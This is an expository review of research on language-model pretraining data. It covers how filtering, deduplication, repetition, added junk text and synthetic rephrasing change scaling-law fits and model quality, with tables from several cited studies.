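The researchers started with 3 trillion tokens of English web pages from Common Crawl. Filters produced 14 of the corpora. Some removed offensive pages, badly formatted pages or near-copies, and others sorted pages by sentence length or by PageRank, a score based on links from other pages. For the other nine, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote pages as encyclopedia-style articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. They used each kind of rewritten text alone and in two mixtures with the original pages. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion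 tokens, without repeating any text, and tested them on held-out web pages and text from many other sources.

The best corpus often depended on the scale, as with two mixtures of question-and-answer text and original pages. The lower rows of the table give the loss that the fitted constants predict for each compute budget, if the developer splits the budget optimally between parameters and tokens.

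| | One third questions and answers | Two thirds questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5,445 | 14,201 |
| α | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| B | 4,791 | 4,194 |
| β | 0.341 | 0.337 |
| E | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| Loss at 10²² operations | 2.54 | 2.39 |
| Loss at 10²⁴ operations | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Loss at 10²⁶ operations | 1.61 | 1.67 |

The curves cross at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times Chinchilla's compute. The mixture with more rewritten text is the better choice only below that amount. Its size and data terms are smaller at all three budgets, and the curves cross only because its floor is 0.12 higher. That difference matters more as compute grows and the other terms shrink.

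The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on the corpus. At 10²⁴ operations, the constants imply about 60 tokens per parameter for the first mixture and about 250 for the second. Among the filtered corpora, at the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, Ardalani and colleagues report best ratios that differ by a factor of up to 182. A developer who used the same ratio for every corpus could therefore choose a model that is too large or too small for the compute available.

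### How far to trust the crossings

The largest models trained on the rewritten mixtures had 3 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 200 billion tokens. Even a run that combined the two would use only 1/600 of the compute at the crossing. Rounding in the published exponents alone could move the crossing by a factor of ten.

The constants for the filtered corpora are less believable still. For the corpus left after the formatting filters, they imply that Llama 3.1 405B's compute would be best spent training a model of about 5 billion parameters on more than 10¹⁵ tokens, about five times as many as the DataComp-LM team extracted from Common Crawl. If the losses are in nats, the same constants predict a loss of about 10 for a billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens. That is only slightly better than the 11.8 expected from guessing at random from the vocabulary, so the losses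 may be in another unit.

The fits also imply that removing exact copies, which made up 17 percent of the text, reduces the compute needed a hundredfold. At Llama 3.1 405B's budget, about three quarters of the gap between the two curves comes from the difference between their fitted floors, 0.50 and 0.05, neither of which is plausible for real text.

Ardalani and colleagues investigated this weakness by fitting the standard formula to 299 pairs of training and test text. In 59 percent of them, the floor came out below 0.1. This failure occurred in 82 percent of pairs with fewer than 30 data points and 26 percent of those with more than 45. When they pulled the floor towards an estimate based on word frequencies, the failure rate fell to 3 percent and the differences between corpora remained. This is fairly good evidence that filtering and rewriting change more than a multiplier, even though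 the exact constants and crossings are unreliable.

Some of the variation in exponents could still come from the fitting, because over a limited range of data sizes, a steep curve with a large coefficient can pass through almost the same points as a shallow curve with a small one. Corpora with a higher exponent β nearly always had a higher coefficient B as well, with a rank correlation of 0.96 among the filtered corpora. Ardalani and colleagues interpret this as a real tension, since a higher exponent lowers the loss while a higher coefficient raises it.

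The ranking of the filtered corpora by β also depends on the test text. Rankings on different test texts had an average correlation of only 0.32, compared with 0.91 for the rewritten corpora. A filter that appears to improve the exponent on one kind of text may therefore not improve it on another.

### Redundant text and slowing gains

A corpus can also become less useful as a model trains on more of it, because later documents resemble earlier ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, looked for this effect in more than 400 models of 20 million to 7 billion parameters. They represented texts as points, with similar texts close together, and measured how densely the points clustered. The Pile, a public collection from 22 kinds of source, had a density of 0.64. Deduplication lowered it to 0.56, and selecting texts from sparser regions lowered it to 0.47. Models trained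 on the denser text improved more slowly as training went on.

In terms of the formula, the exponent would be falling during training, so a developer who extrapolated from the early part of a run would expect too much. Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected law that multiplies the data term by

R = 1 + 1/(1 + e^(−0.0081 × D/N))

and makes a similar correction to the size term. Between 20 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 70B's 214, this makes the data term 20 percent larger than it would otherwise be. In a test on runs of 500 billion tokens, the corrected law cut the average prediction error from 2.5 percent to 0.2 percent.

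However, R depends only on the ratio of tokens to parameters, so it is the same for a redundant corpus as for a varied one. The better predictions are therefore evidence about overtraining, not redundancy. For benchmark performance, the researchers fit a separate factor for each corpus, but they give no rule for calculating it from the density. Their theoretical formula for redundant text doesn't provide one either. As printed, it makes performance fall as the corpus grows, when performance should rise more and more slowly. Their comparison of dense and sparse corpora is useful evidence that redundancy slows progress, but it gives no way to predict by how much.

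### Can selection beat the power law?

Under a power law with an exponent of 1/3, cutting the data term to a tenth takes a thousand times as much text. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that a developer can do much better by pruning, or discarding the least useful examples. As a model learns, a random new example adds less and less new information. If a score ranks the examples well enough, a developer can keep only those that still add information. In theory, the error can then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, so each further batch of the same size cuts the error by the same factor.

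Sorscher and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with three standard image datasets, and the error did fall faster than a power law. The studies described here include no comparable result for language models. The theory counts only the examples that the developer keeps, so the pool they come from has to grow faster than the training set. It also depends on a very good ranking of the examples. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods based on scoring examples generally fail when they keep 30 percent or less of the data, which is where the theory predicts the largest gains.

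Web filters keep far less than 30 percent and still help, but they start from raw pages that are mostly junk, whereas people had already chosen and labelled the pictures in the image collections. Removing junk can give a one-time gain. To change the shape of the scaling curve, a filter would have to keep finding more useful text as training grows. Current quality scores probably can't do this, since Gao found that stricter selection eventually made models worse.

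### What determines the exponent

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, derive the exponent for kernel regression, a method that predicts a number for a new input from its similarity to known examples. They break the variation in the data into independent directions and rank them from largest to smallest. If the variation in the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−b), the error falls with the number of examples n as n^(−a), where

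a = 2s/(2s + 1/b)

Here s measures how smooth the relationship to be learned is. If s is 0.5, raising b from 1.2 to 5 raises the exponent from 0.55 to 0.83, so learning is faster when a few directions hold most of the variation. (The paper writes β for b and prints the decay as i^(−1/β), but its proofs and conclusions require i^(−β).)

Bi and Calhoun use "redundancy" to mean 1/b, which is high when the variation is spread over many directions, rather than to mean duplicate documents. Copying every document ten times would leave the directions and their variation unchanged, so the formula doesn't predict that removing the copies would change the exponent.

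In a separate analysis of examples that depend on one another, the dependence multiplies the number of examples needed but doesn't change the exponent. If each example has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, nine examples count as one. In a mixture of sources, the source whose error falls most slowly sets the exponent. Adding good text to a corpus would then lower the error without improving the long-run rate, as long as any text from the slowest source remains.

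These results apply to language models only under strong assumptions. The extension to transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, assumes that the variation follows a power law and keeps nearly the same decay throughout training. Bi and Calhoun tested the theory only on simulated data. They did not measure s for real text, so the formula can fit almost any exponent between 0 and 1.

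A newer theory, presented by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicts the data exponent from two properties of a corpus. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The other is how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. The formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions closely matched the measured curves of models trained from scratch on two quite different corpora, TinyStories and WikiText.

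If this holds for large web corpora, a filter that changes these two properties will change the exponent, and a developer could estimate the change before training. Simpler statistics don't seem to be enough. Ardalani and colleagues measured how steeply word frequencies fall from common to rare words in their filtered corpora and found that this steepness had almost no correlation with β (−0.005).

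### Is there one exchange rate?

The constants from the 23-corpus study can be turned into exchange rates. The table gives the number of original web tokens that would leave the same data term as one token of the rewritten text:

| Training tokens | One third questions and answers | All questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 billion | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 trillion | 3.7 | 1.6 |

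The rate rises for the mixture because its β is 0.341, compared with 0.321 for the original pages, and falls for the pure question-and-answer text because its β is 0.291. Rewriting also changed the size term, which these rates don't capture. For a model with a billion parameters, that term is 1.28 on the original pages and 1.11 on the mixture, and no multiplier on D can account for the difference.

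The exchange rate between quality and quantity therefore depends on the pair of corpora, the test text and the scale. Over a limited range of scale, a multiplier is still a useful approximation. In the table, using ten times as many tokens changes the rate by about a fifth or less, so a trial run can guide a run ten times larger. Over a factor of a thousand, the changes add up, and any difference in the floor may outweigh them. A developer can reduce the risk of misjudging a larger run by comparing the corpora at several sizes and checking whether one corpus's lead over the other shrinks as fast as the data term. All of these rates assume fresh text.

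## Does filtering stop paying as compute grows?

When a long training run uses up the text that a strict filter leaves, the developer can repeat that text or add new text of lower quality. With more compute, the model trains on the good text more times and learns less from each pass, so adding the lower-quality text becomes more attractive.

### A reversal with captioned images

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. It compared a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web with the tenth of that pool that passes a popular filter. The filter keeps a pair only if an existing model rates the caption as a close enough match for the image.

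In runs of 128 million examples, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 visual tasks by 7.5 percentage points, even though the model saw each filtered pair ten times. Beyond about 450 million examples, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered pairs had seen each one about 35 times, compared with three or four times for a model trained on the whole pool.

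To predict such reversals, the researchers start from a simple scaling law, y = a × n^b + d. Here y is the error, n is the number of examples seen, d is the floor and b is a negative number. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls, so b measures how useful the examples are. They assume that this usefulness halves every τ passes, so that on pass k the exponent is

b_k = b × (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)

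The fitted b was −0.18 for the best-ranked tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. If τ were 3, the best tenth would have an exponent of −0.09 on its fourth pass, so new pairs from the fourth-best tenth would lower the error faster. The fitted curves cross at about that point.

The best share of the pool to keep therefore depends on the length of training. In the fitted curves, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, is highest with the top 10 percent for training runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20 percent for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent for longer runs. Goyal and colleagues derived the curves for the larger shares from separate fits to each tenth of the pool, and training runs on the combined data agreed with those curves.

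The number of passes at which filtering stops helping may not carry over to language models, or even to larger image collections. CLIP training compares each image with other images' captions, so a pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons and may remain useful for many more passes.

### Looser filters for larger models

Repetition caused the reversal with images. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that looser filters also suit larger language models, even when no text repeats.

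The study introduces BETR, a filter that selects documents similar to benchmark examples. The researchers took training examples from ten benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents. For each example, they ranked the documents by similarity to it, then scored each document by its best rank across all the examples. They trained a small classifier to predict these scores and used it to rank the whole pool.

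The BETR paper compared filters by training more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations each. BETR's compute multiplier over the DataComp-LM filter was 2.1, so a developer using the older filter would need 2.1 times as much compute to reach the same average score. The multiplier over no filter was 4.7. On one of the two data pools, that multiplier ranged from 10.4 for easy school science questions to 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

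Some of this gain is specialization. On 39 other tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on BETR's selection from one pool scored 44.2, the same as a model trained on the unfiltered pool. A model trained on the DataComp-LM filter's selection scored 46.3.

To find out how strict the filter should be, the researchers kept the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent of tokens and fitted a formula for the best percentage, F, at a compute budget of C operations:

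- On Nemotron-CC, a 6.3-trillion-token corpus from Nvidia, F = 0.00004 × C^0.25.
- On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the 24-trillion-token corpus from which the DataComp-LM classifier makes its selection, F = 0.006 × C^0.14.

Both formulas give about 4 percent at 10²⁰ operations. At 10²³, they give 22 percent for Nemotron-CC and 10 percent for DCLM-RefinedWeb, and the best of the four tested shares would be the top 30 percent and the top 10 percent, respectively. Nemotron-CC is probably the cleaner pool, since it produced better models when neither pool was filtered, and strict filtering helps a cleaner pool less. Extended far beyond the experiments, the formulas reach 100 percent at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations for Nemotron-CC and 10³⁰ for DCLM-RefinedWeb. Neither figure can serve as a forecast, because they differ so widely even though both pools are English web text.

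These formulas assume that a developer splits compute optimally between model size and training tokens. When the researchers fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and trained it for longer, the best share grew much more slowly, as D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens. For a run of 15 trillion tokens on Nemotron-CC, that formula gives a best share of about 13 percent, compared with about 35 percent from the first formula when the same compute is split optimally.

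Looser filters therefore mainly benefit larger models, while a small, heavily overtrained model still does best with a strict one. But 13 percent of Nemotron-CC is only about 800 billion tokens. A 15-trillion-token run would go through them about 18 times, and the formulas don't account for repetition.

### Repeating the best tenth

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested whether strict filtering is still worthwhile when it forces a developer to repeat text. They trained two models, each with 12.6 billion parameters, on 252 billion tokens. One made a single pass over RefinedWeb text, which had been filtered by simple rules but not by a quality classifier. The other made ten passes over the tenth of that text that the DataComp-LM classifier ranked highest. The second model was better, and repeating the best tenth also gave the better model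 at smaller compute budgets.

The result depended on stronger weight decay, which limits overfitting. The table gives the average score on 22 tasks for models trained on the filtered text.

| Passes over the filtered text | Usual weight decay | Twice the usual | Three times the usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

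At ten passes over the data, doubling the weight decay reversed more than half of the harm from repetition. A developer who kept the usual weight decay could wrongly conclude that the filter was too strict.

The comparison gave the larger, less strictly filtered corpus only one pass, so its result applies when a developer has enough compute for about one pass through that corpus. Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute, because a developer could then repeat the larger corpus a few times instead of repeating the strictly filtered one dozens of times. They also found that the filtered text tolerated fewer repeats when a run had fewer tokens per parameter.

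### Training on everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this case of scarce text and ample compute in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They asked how good a model can get from a given pool of text with unlimited compute. For each version of the data, they increased model size and training length until the gains leveled off or they ran out of compute.

Their source was the 240-trillion-token pool from *DataComp-LM*. The pool was "unfiltered" in that nobody had removed any documents, but *DataComp-LM* had already extracted the text carefully from the HTML.

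The researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, tuning the weight decay for each. On the smallest sample, they compared the full text with five filtered versions:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| No heavy repetition within a document | 45.3% | 304 million |
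| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DataComp-LM pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

At low compute, the models trained on unfiltered text were the worst. With 15 million parameters, such a model seemed unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on text from the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens. With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on unfiltered text eventually reached a lower loss than those trained on any of the filtered text, and this happened sooner for larger models. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text.

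Mohri and colleagues averaged the loss over English web pages from C4, educational pages from FineWeb-Edu and a collection of model-written texts. Nearly three quarters of the unfiltered tokens had failed the English filter, so it is surprising that training on them improved predictions of clean English.

With enough parameters and training, the unfiltered pool still gave a lower loss when the DataComp-LM version was increased from its proportional share of 14 million tokens to 100 million. The increase was meant to check whether 14 million tokens is too little for any model of this size.

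However, loss may understate the benefit of a quality filter, because Nait Saada and colleagues found that such filters can raise test scores without lowering the loss on good text. Mohri and colleagues saw roughly the same trends on three benchmarks of simple questions as in the loss, but the scores were noisy. Their evidence is weaker for the knowledge-heavy tests on which filters help most, because their models were trained on too little text to answer the questions.

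### Adding junk on purpose

To test whether the benefit of unfiltered web text extends to any text, the researchers added two kinds of artificial junk to the 670-million-token pool. For the first, they made up 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. For the second, they took real web documents that were not already in the pool and shuffled their words.

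Both kinds made the smallest model worse. Random strings did less harm as models grew, and a small amount, one fifth the size of the pool, even improved the results. Shuffled documents were more useful. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the pool plus shuffled text overtook models trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the pool, the largest amount tested. With that much, the model had not caught up after 100 billion tokens, but its loss was still falling.

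A model can still learn from shuffled text that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together. Random strings hold no such information, so their small benefit must have another cause. The researchers suggest that random strings may limit overfitting, or that their spacing and word lengths resemble those of real text.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* reports that random tokens raise the loss, but in its experiments the random tokens replaced real text in runs of fixed length. In the experiments discussed here, the researchers added junk to the real text and kept training until it stopped helping. Junk therefore wastes compute in both cases, but this may not matter to a developer with compute to spare.

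Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of model size by capacity. A large model can handle bad text with components that don't interfere with those it uses for good text, while a small model has to share. They prove this for a very simple linear model that can hold only r independent patterns. If the patterns in the training data have strengths σ₁², σ₂² and so on, from strongest to weakest, the lowest error the model can reach is

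σ²_{r+1} + σ²_{r+2} + … + unavoidable noise

Suppose the good text contains two patterns, with strengths of 5 and 3, and the junk contains one with a strength of 4. A model with room for two patterns minimizes its error by learning the two strongest, so the junk pattern displaces the useful pattern of strength 3. A model with room for three learns all of them, so the junk does no harm.

The proof assumes that the model can tell from the input which kind of text it is reading. One language-model result suggests that this matters. With shuffled text added, a 330-million-parameter model predicted web pages better on average, but not on the first token of a document, where it can't yet tell whether the words are in order. The proof also assumes unlimited data, so it can explain why junk stops doing harm but not why extra low-quality text would help.

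### When bad text does lasting harm

Extra capacity doesn't help if the bad text is wrong but otherwise looks just like good text. A model trained repeatedly on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital, however large it is.

Mohri and colleagues work out when a filter helps in such cases. They treat the model's answer as a vote among similar passages in its training text. Let p be the share of those passages that support the right answer. Let q be the fraction of wrong passages that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right passages that it keeps. The filter then lowers the loss on that question by

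−ln(p + (1 − p) × q)

If 92 percent of the relevant passages are right, a perfect filter (q = 0) lowers the loss by 0.08 nats, and one that keeps wrong passages half as often as right ones lowers it by 0.04. A filter that keeps wrong passages twice as often as right ones raises the loss by about 0.08. The effect therefore depends on whether the filter can separate true passages from false ones, and a classifier trained to recognize an educational style may not be able to. A very strict filter can also raise the loss by removing nearly all the passages relevant to a question.

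The researchers estimated p by searching Common Crawl for documents matching the keywords of MMLU questions in four subjects and asking GPT-5 mini whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most documents did neither. In medical genetics, an average of 2.8 documents supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it, a ratio of about 12 to 1. The ratio was slightly higher in astronomy and college biology, and in world religions they found no documents that contradicted the answer.

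This is reassuring about plain factual errors in those subjects, but the sample is narrow. The researchers chose subjects with rare keywords so that the search would work, and people who use rare technical terms probably make fewer mistakes than average. The count is also weak evidence about topics on which many web pages repeat the same myth.

### The extrapolation to 10³⁰ operations

A 670-million-token sample is tiny compared with the web, so Mohri and colleagues measured how the crossing point moves as the pool grows, comparing the unfiltered text only with the RefinedWeb version. For a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass on the 670-million-token pool, three passes on a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten on a pool of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. For an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb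 on the smallest pool but seemed unable to do so on the largest.

The researchers then estimated how much compute the crossing would take for the full 240 trillion tokens. They did this in two ways, first by fixing the number of training tokens per parameter at 600, a ratio taken from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, and then by fixing the number of passes at four. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations, but they describe very different training runs:

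| | 600 tokens per parameter | Four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17 trillion | 170 trillion |
| Training tokens | 10,000 trillion | 960 trillion |
| Passes over the pool | 42 | 4 |
| Tokens per parameter | 600 | 5.5 |

The paper puts the largest existing pre-training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one two-thousandth of that amount. It also cites a forecast of 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would still be only a tenth of the amount needed.

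The two estimates agree closely, and each fit explains more than 99 percent of the variation, but the support is weaker than these figures suggest because each line runs through only a handful of points, one for each model size, which the researchers read off other fitted curves. Some of the underlying crossings are also predictions, because the runs ended before the unfiltered text had caught up. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested. The crossing for a billion-parameter model on the largest tested pool took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than a billion in compute.

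The estimate also compares models of the same size. At the crossing, the unfiltered text only matches the best loss that a model of that size can reach by training on RefinedWeb text. A developer with the filtered text might reach that loss sooner and could spend the remaining compute on a larger model, which would raise the real break-even point.

Developers are therefore unlikely to abandon filtering altogether soon. The more practical result is that a filter chosen in a small trial run will usually be too strict for a much larger model. This trend agrees with the image experiments and the BETR formulas.

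### From small pools to real training runs

Duplicates could also move the break-even point, because a larger random sample of the web contains a larger share of them. Fang and colleagues found near-duplicates among 33 percent of the documents in a small version of the DataComp-LM corpus, but among 83 percent when they built the corpus from 20 times as much of the crawl. The share was lower in RefinedWeb. At full scale, strictly filtered data may therefore contain less distinct text than its token count suggests, which would favor looser filtering.

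Mohri and colleagues used only dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks of parameters. The researchers warn that such models may be less stable and need more carefully chosen data.

Other evidence suggests that mixtures of experts especially need fresh text. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense models and mixtures of experts with 80 million to 1 billion parameters in use per token. At the smallest size, dense models could train on the same text about eight times with little harm, while mixtures of experts began to get worse at four passes. By 32 passes, mixtures of experts had gone from their usual lead over dense models to doing worse. The harm depended on the total number of parameters, including those not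 in use on a given token. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, let mixtures of experts outperform dense models again, even at 64 passes, but did not fully make up for the lack of fresh text.

In the same study, one pass over raw Common Crawl text gave a lower loss than 32 passes over the DataComp-LM selection. This adds to Mohri and colleagues' result, because both runs used the same compute and the models were small. But the 32 passes put the selection at a disadvantage. Fang and colleagues found that even ten passes were harmful at the usual weight decay. Jha and colleagues think a moderate filter with a moderate number of repeats would probably beat both extremes.

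They also found that dense models may deteriorate faster with repetition when at least half of their text is unfiltered. If this holds for large models, it counts against the version of the 10³⁰ estimate that involves 42 passes over the whole pool.

The pool contains only pages from before 2023. Later crawls contain more AI-written text, and Mohri and colleagues consider its effect unclear. They also left out synthetic data. If poor web text helps because it contains information missing from the good text, they expect that adding synthetic data would only delay the crossing. If poor text helps mainly by limiting overfitting, synthetic data might do that better.

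### Weighting text instead of discarding it

In all these experiments, filtering means either keeping a document or discarding it, and the unfiltered runs use web text in the proportions the crawl collected. A developer can instead keep most of the text and train the model on the better parts more often.

Fang and colleagues tried this with individual documents, building training sets of 138 billion tokens for 7-billion-parameter models. When they could choose from the full 3.8 trillion tokens of the DataComp-LM corpus, the best method was to take one copy of each top-ranked document. It scored 46.1, compared with 44.4 for a random sample. When they could choose from only 280 billion tokens with many duplicates, the best method was to include up to five copies of a document, with more copies for higher quality scores. This scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for taking only the top documents.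 The difference is small, but it suggests that repeating documents according to their quality becomes more useful as text gets scarcer.

The right number of copies also depends on scale. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined four kinds of valuable text, namely code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medicine. Larger models did best with fewer repeats when the amount of training data stayed fixed, but with more repeats when it grew in proportion to model size. The study also cites evidence that a model may fail to learn the facts in a specialized source unless that source makes up more than a certain share of the training data. Adding unweighted web text could push a valuable source below that threshold, and longer training might not make up for it.

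The open-source project Marin applies weighting to a very large corpus. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the project combined 152 public datasets totaling 25.25 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates across all the datasets cut 2.13 trillion tokens, and removing documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark cut another 14 billion, leaving about 23 trillion.

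Marin's developers then sorted the documents into 40 topics and five bands of quality, which gave 200 groups. They set the quality thresholds separately for prose, code and mathematics, so that code wasn't judged by standards meant for prose. They trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the groups and used the results to fit a formula that predicts benchmark scores from each group's weight. They then used the formula to choose the mixture for a large run.

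Held describes some documents as worth repeating many times and others as poor but still useful, because users will give a model messy text. This approach treats the value of poor text as something to measure for each group of documents. However, it does not test raw web text, because most of Marin's tokens come from datasets that other organizations had already cleaned.

Weights learned from small models may also be too strict for a large one. In the BETR experiments, the best share of the pool to keep rose from about 3 percent to as much as 30 percent as compute grew a thousandfold, so a mixture tuned on small runs could give the lower bands too little weight. The number of repeats can also mislead, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' Wikipedia experiments. Their remedy was to shrink the scarce source in proportion to the trial run, and a developer could do the same for each of the 200 groups.

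## Can rewritten or generated text stand in for new human text?

A developer can have a language model rewrite a poor web page instead of keeping it as it is or discarding it. Synthetic data is text that a model has written or rewritten. It makes the choice between quantity and quality less clear-cut, because a rewritten page may be better than the original and also gives the model being trained new wording to learn from.

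*From Data to Device*, which describes a German model, tested rewriting on 83.9 billion tokens of web text that had scored poorly for educational value. Qwen3-8B, an existing 8-billion-parameter model, rewrote each document in the style of an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog. The rewritten text came to 73.3 billion tokens, probably because Qwen3-8B left out repetition and chatter. A model trained only on this text did about as well as models trained on pages that had originally scored well. A strict filter would have discarded the original documents, so rewriting added about 73 billion usable tokens.

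Rephrasing starts from a real document. A developer can also give a model only a topic or an outline and let it supply the content, which is how Microsoft made the textbooks for its phi models. A more cautious use is cleaning, in which the model picks out the useful part of a page and ideally adds nothing.

### One page, rewritten twice

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of rephrasing. The source text is a shop's page for an intercooler, a part that cools the air entering an engine, for 1978 to 1989 Porsche 911s. The product's name appears three times among bits of menu text such as "More Views", and the page ends with a list of twelve model years. In between, a few sentences explain that the intercooler has twice the cooling area of the original part, so the engine gets cooler air and can produce more power.

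The researchers use a fixed prompt to have a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite up to 2,000 tokens of a page as a full article with the same content in Wikipedia-style English. They use a simple rule to drop articles that are far too short or too long, then shuffle the rest into ordinary web text. For the Porsche page, the model removed the menu, shortened the list of years to a range and kept the cooling figures. It also padded the ending with praise for the product.

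Rephrasing can add mistakes to a page that had none. Given another prompt, which asks for questions and answers that cover the whole page, the model wrote nine pairs, most of them correct. But one pair asks for the cooling area of the original part and answers that it is 100 percent larger than the original part's. Another misreads "bolts in stock location", which means that the new part fits where the old one did, and asks where to install the bolts.

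Generating text from an outline leaves more room for error. To make textbooks, Kang and colleagues had the model turn a web page into an outline of ten chapters and write each chapter from the outline alone. One outline, about the Baltimore Orioles baseball team, mistakenly lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's two training fields. A model writing the chapter can't use the original page to correct the mistake, and it has to supply any details the outline omits.

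### From an experiment to trillions of tokens

Maini and colleagues popularized rephrasing for pre-training in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). They used fairly small models to restate web pages in several styles, which made pre-training more than three times faster, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025). *BeyondWeb* comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, and Maini was one of the paper's two core researchers.

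Nvidia then applied the method to a corpus large enough for a long training run. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) wanted to keep more text than the strict filters of *DataComp-LM* and FineWeb-Edu do. They combined several quality classifiers to find more kinds of good pages, stopped applying simple filtering rules to pages that scored well, and rephrased some of the text. The corpus has 4.4 trillion original tokens and 1.9 trillion synthetic ones.

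Models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens scored about the same on MMLU with the full Nemotron-CC corpus as with the *DataComp-LM* corpus, and more than five points higher with the best part of Nemotron-CC. The full corpus also had four times as many unique real tokens as the *DataComp-LM* corpus, though the difference in total tokens is much smaller because the *DataComp-LM* corpus has so many duplicates. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, beat Llama 3.1 8B by five points on MMLU but by only half a point on average over ten tasks. Su and colleagues made three changes at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of rephrasing.

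Many developers have since adopted rephrasing. *BeyondWeb* names Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers report heavy use of rephrasing or meaningful gains from it. DatologyAI describes building a 20-trillion-token training set for the company Arcee that includes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. These reports show that developers trust the method enough to use it in expensive training runs, but measuring how much it helps requires matched runs with and without it.

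### How much of the mix should be synthetic?

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered Common Crawl text with one kind of synthetic text at a time and measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections, including books, court opinions and film subtitles.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
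|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster in longer runs |
| Generated textbooks only | Notably worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |

They then searched more finely for the best share of each kind of synthetic text, using about 400 models of up to a billion parameters. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, the best share was about 30 percent at every scale they tried, and it generally beat the 50 percent that Maini and colleagues suggested. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50 percent in small runs to 30 percent in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale. Nemotron-CC is also 30 percent synthetic.

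A developer with a good corpus would probably see a smaller speed-up than 5 to 10 times. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so an ordinary filter might have produced part of the gain. The fitted curves also suggest that synthetic text becomes less useful as models grow, with purely rephrased text performing worse than web text for large models. The 23-corpus study by Ardalani and colleagues is consistent with this, since its mixture with less rewritten text performed better at high compute.

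It isn't clear why a mixture of web text and rewrites should work better than either alone. Kang and colleagues found that the rewrites used a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web text. Of all the training sets, plain web text had the word frequencies closest to those of the test text, yet mixtures gave a lower loss, so similarity in word frequencies can't explain the gain. The researchers suspect a trade-off between the clean, dense prose of rewrites and the breadth of web pages.

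### The gain after paying for the rewriting

The *BeyondWeb* researchers trained models of 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. For the synthetic corpora, 60 percent of the tokens came from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, and 40 percent were synthetic. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the scores were:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 56.6 |
| With question-and-answer rewrites | 58.4 |
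| With Cosmopedia, a set of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories | 58.6 |
| With synthetic text from Nemotron-CC | 61.1 |
| With BeyondWeb | 63.7 |

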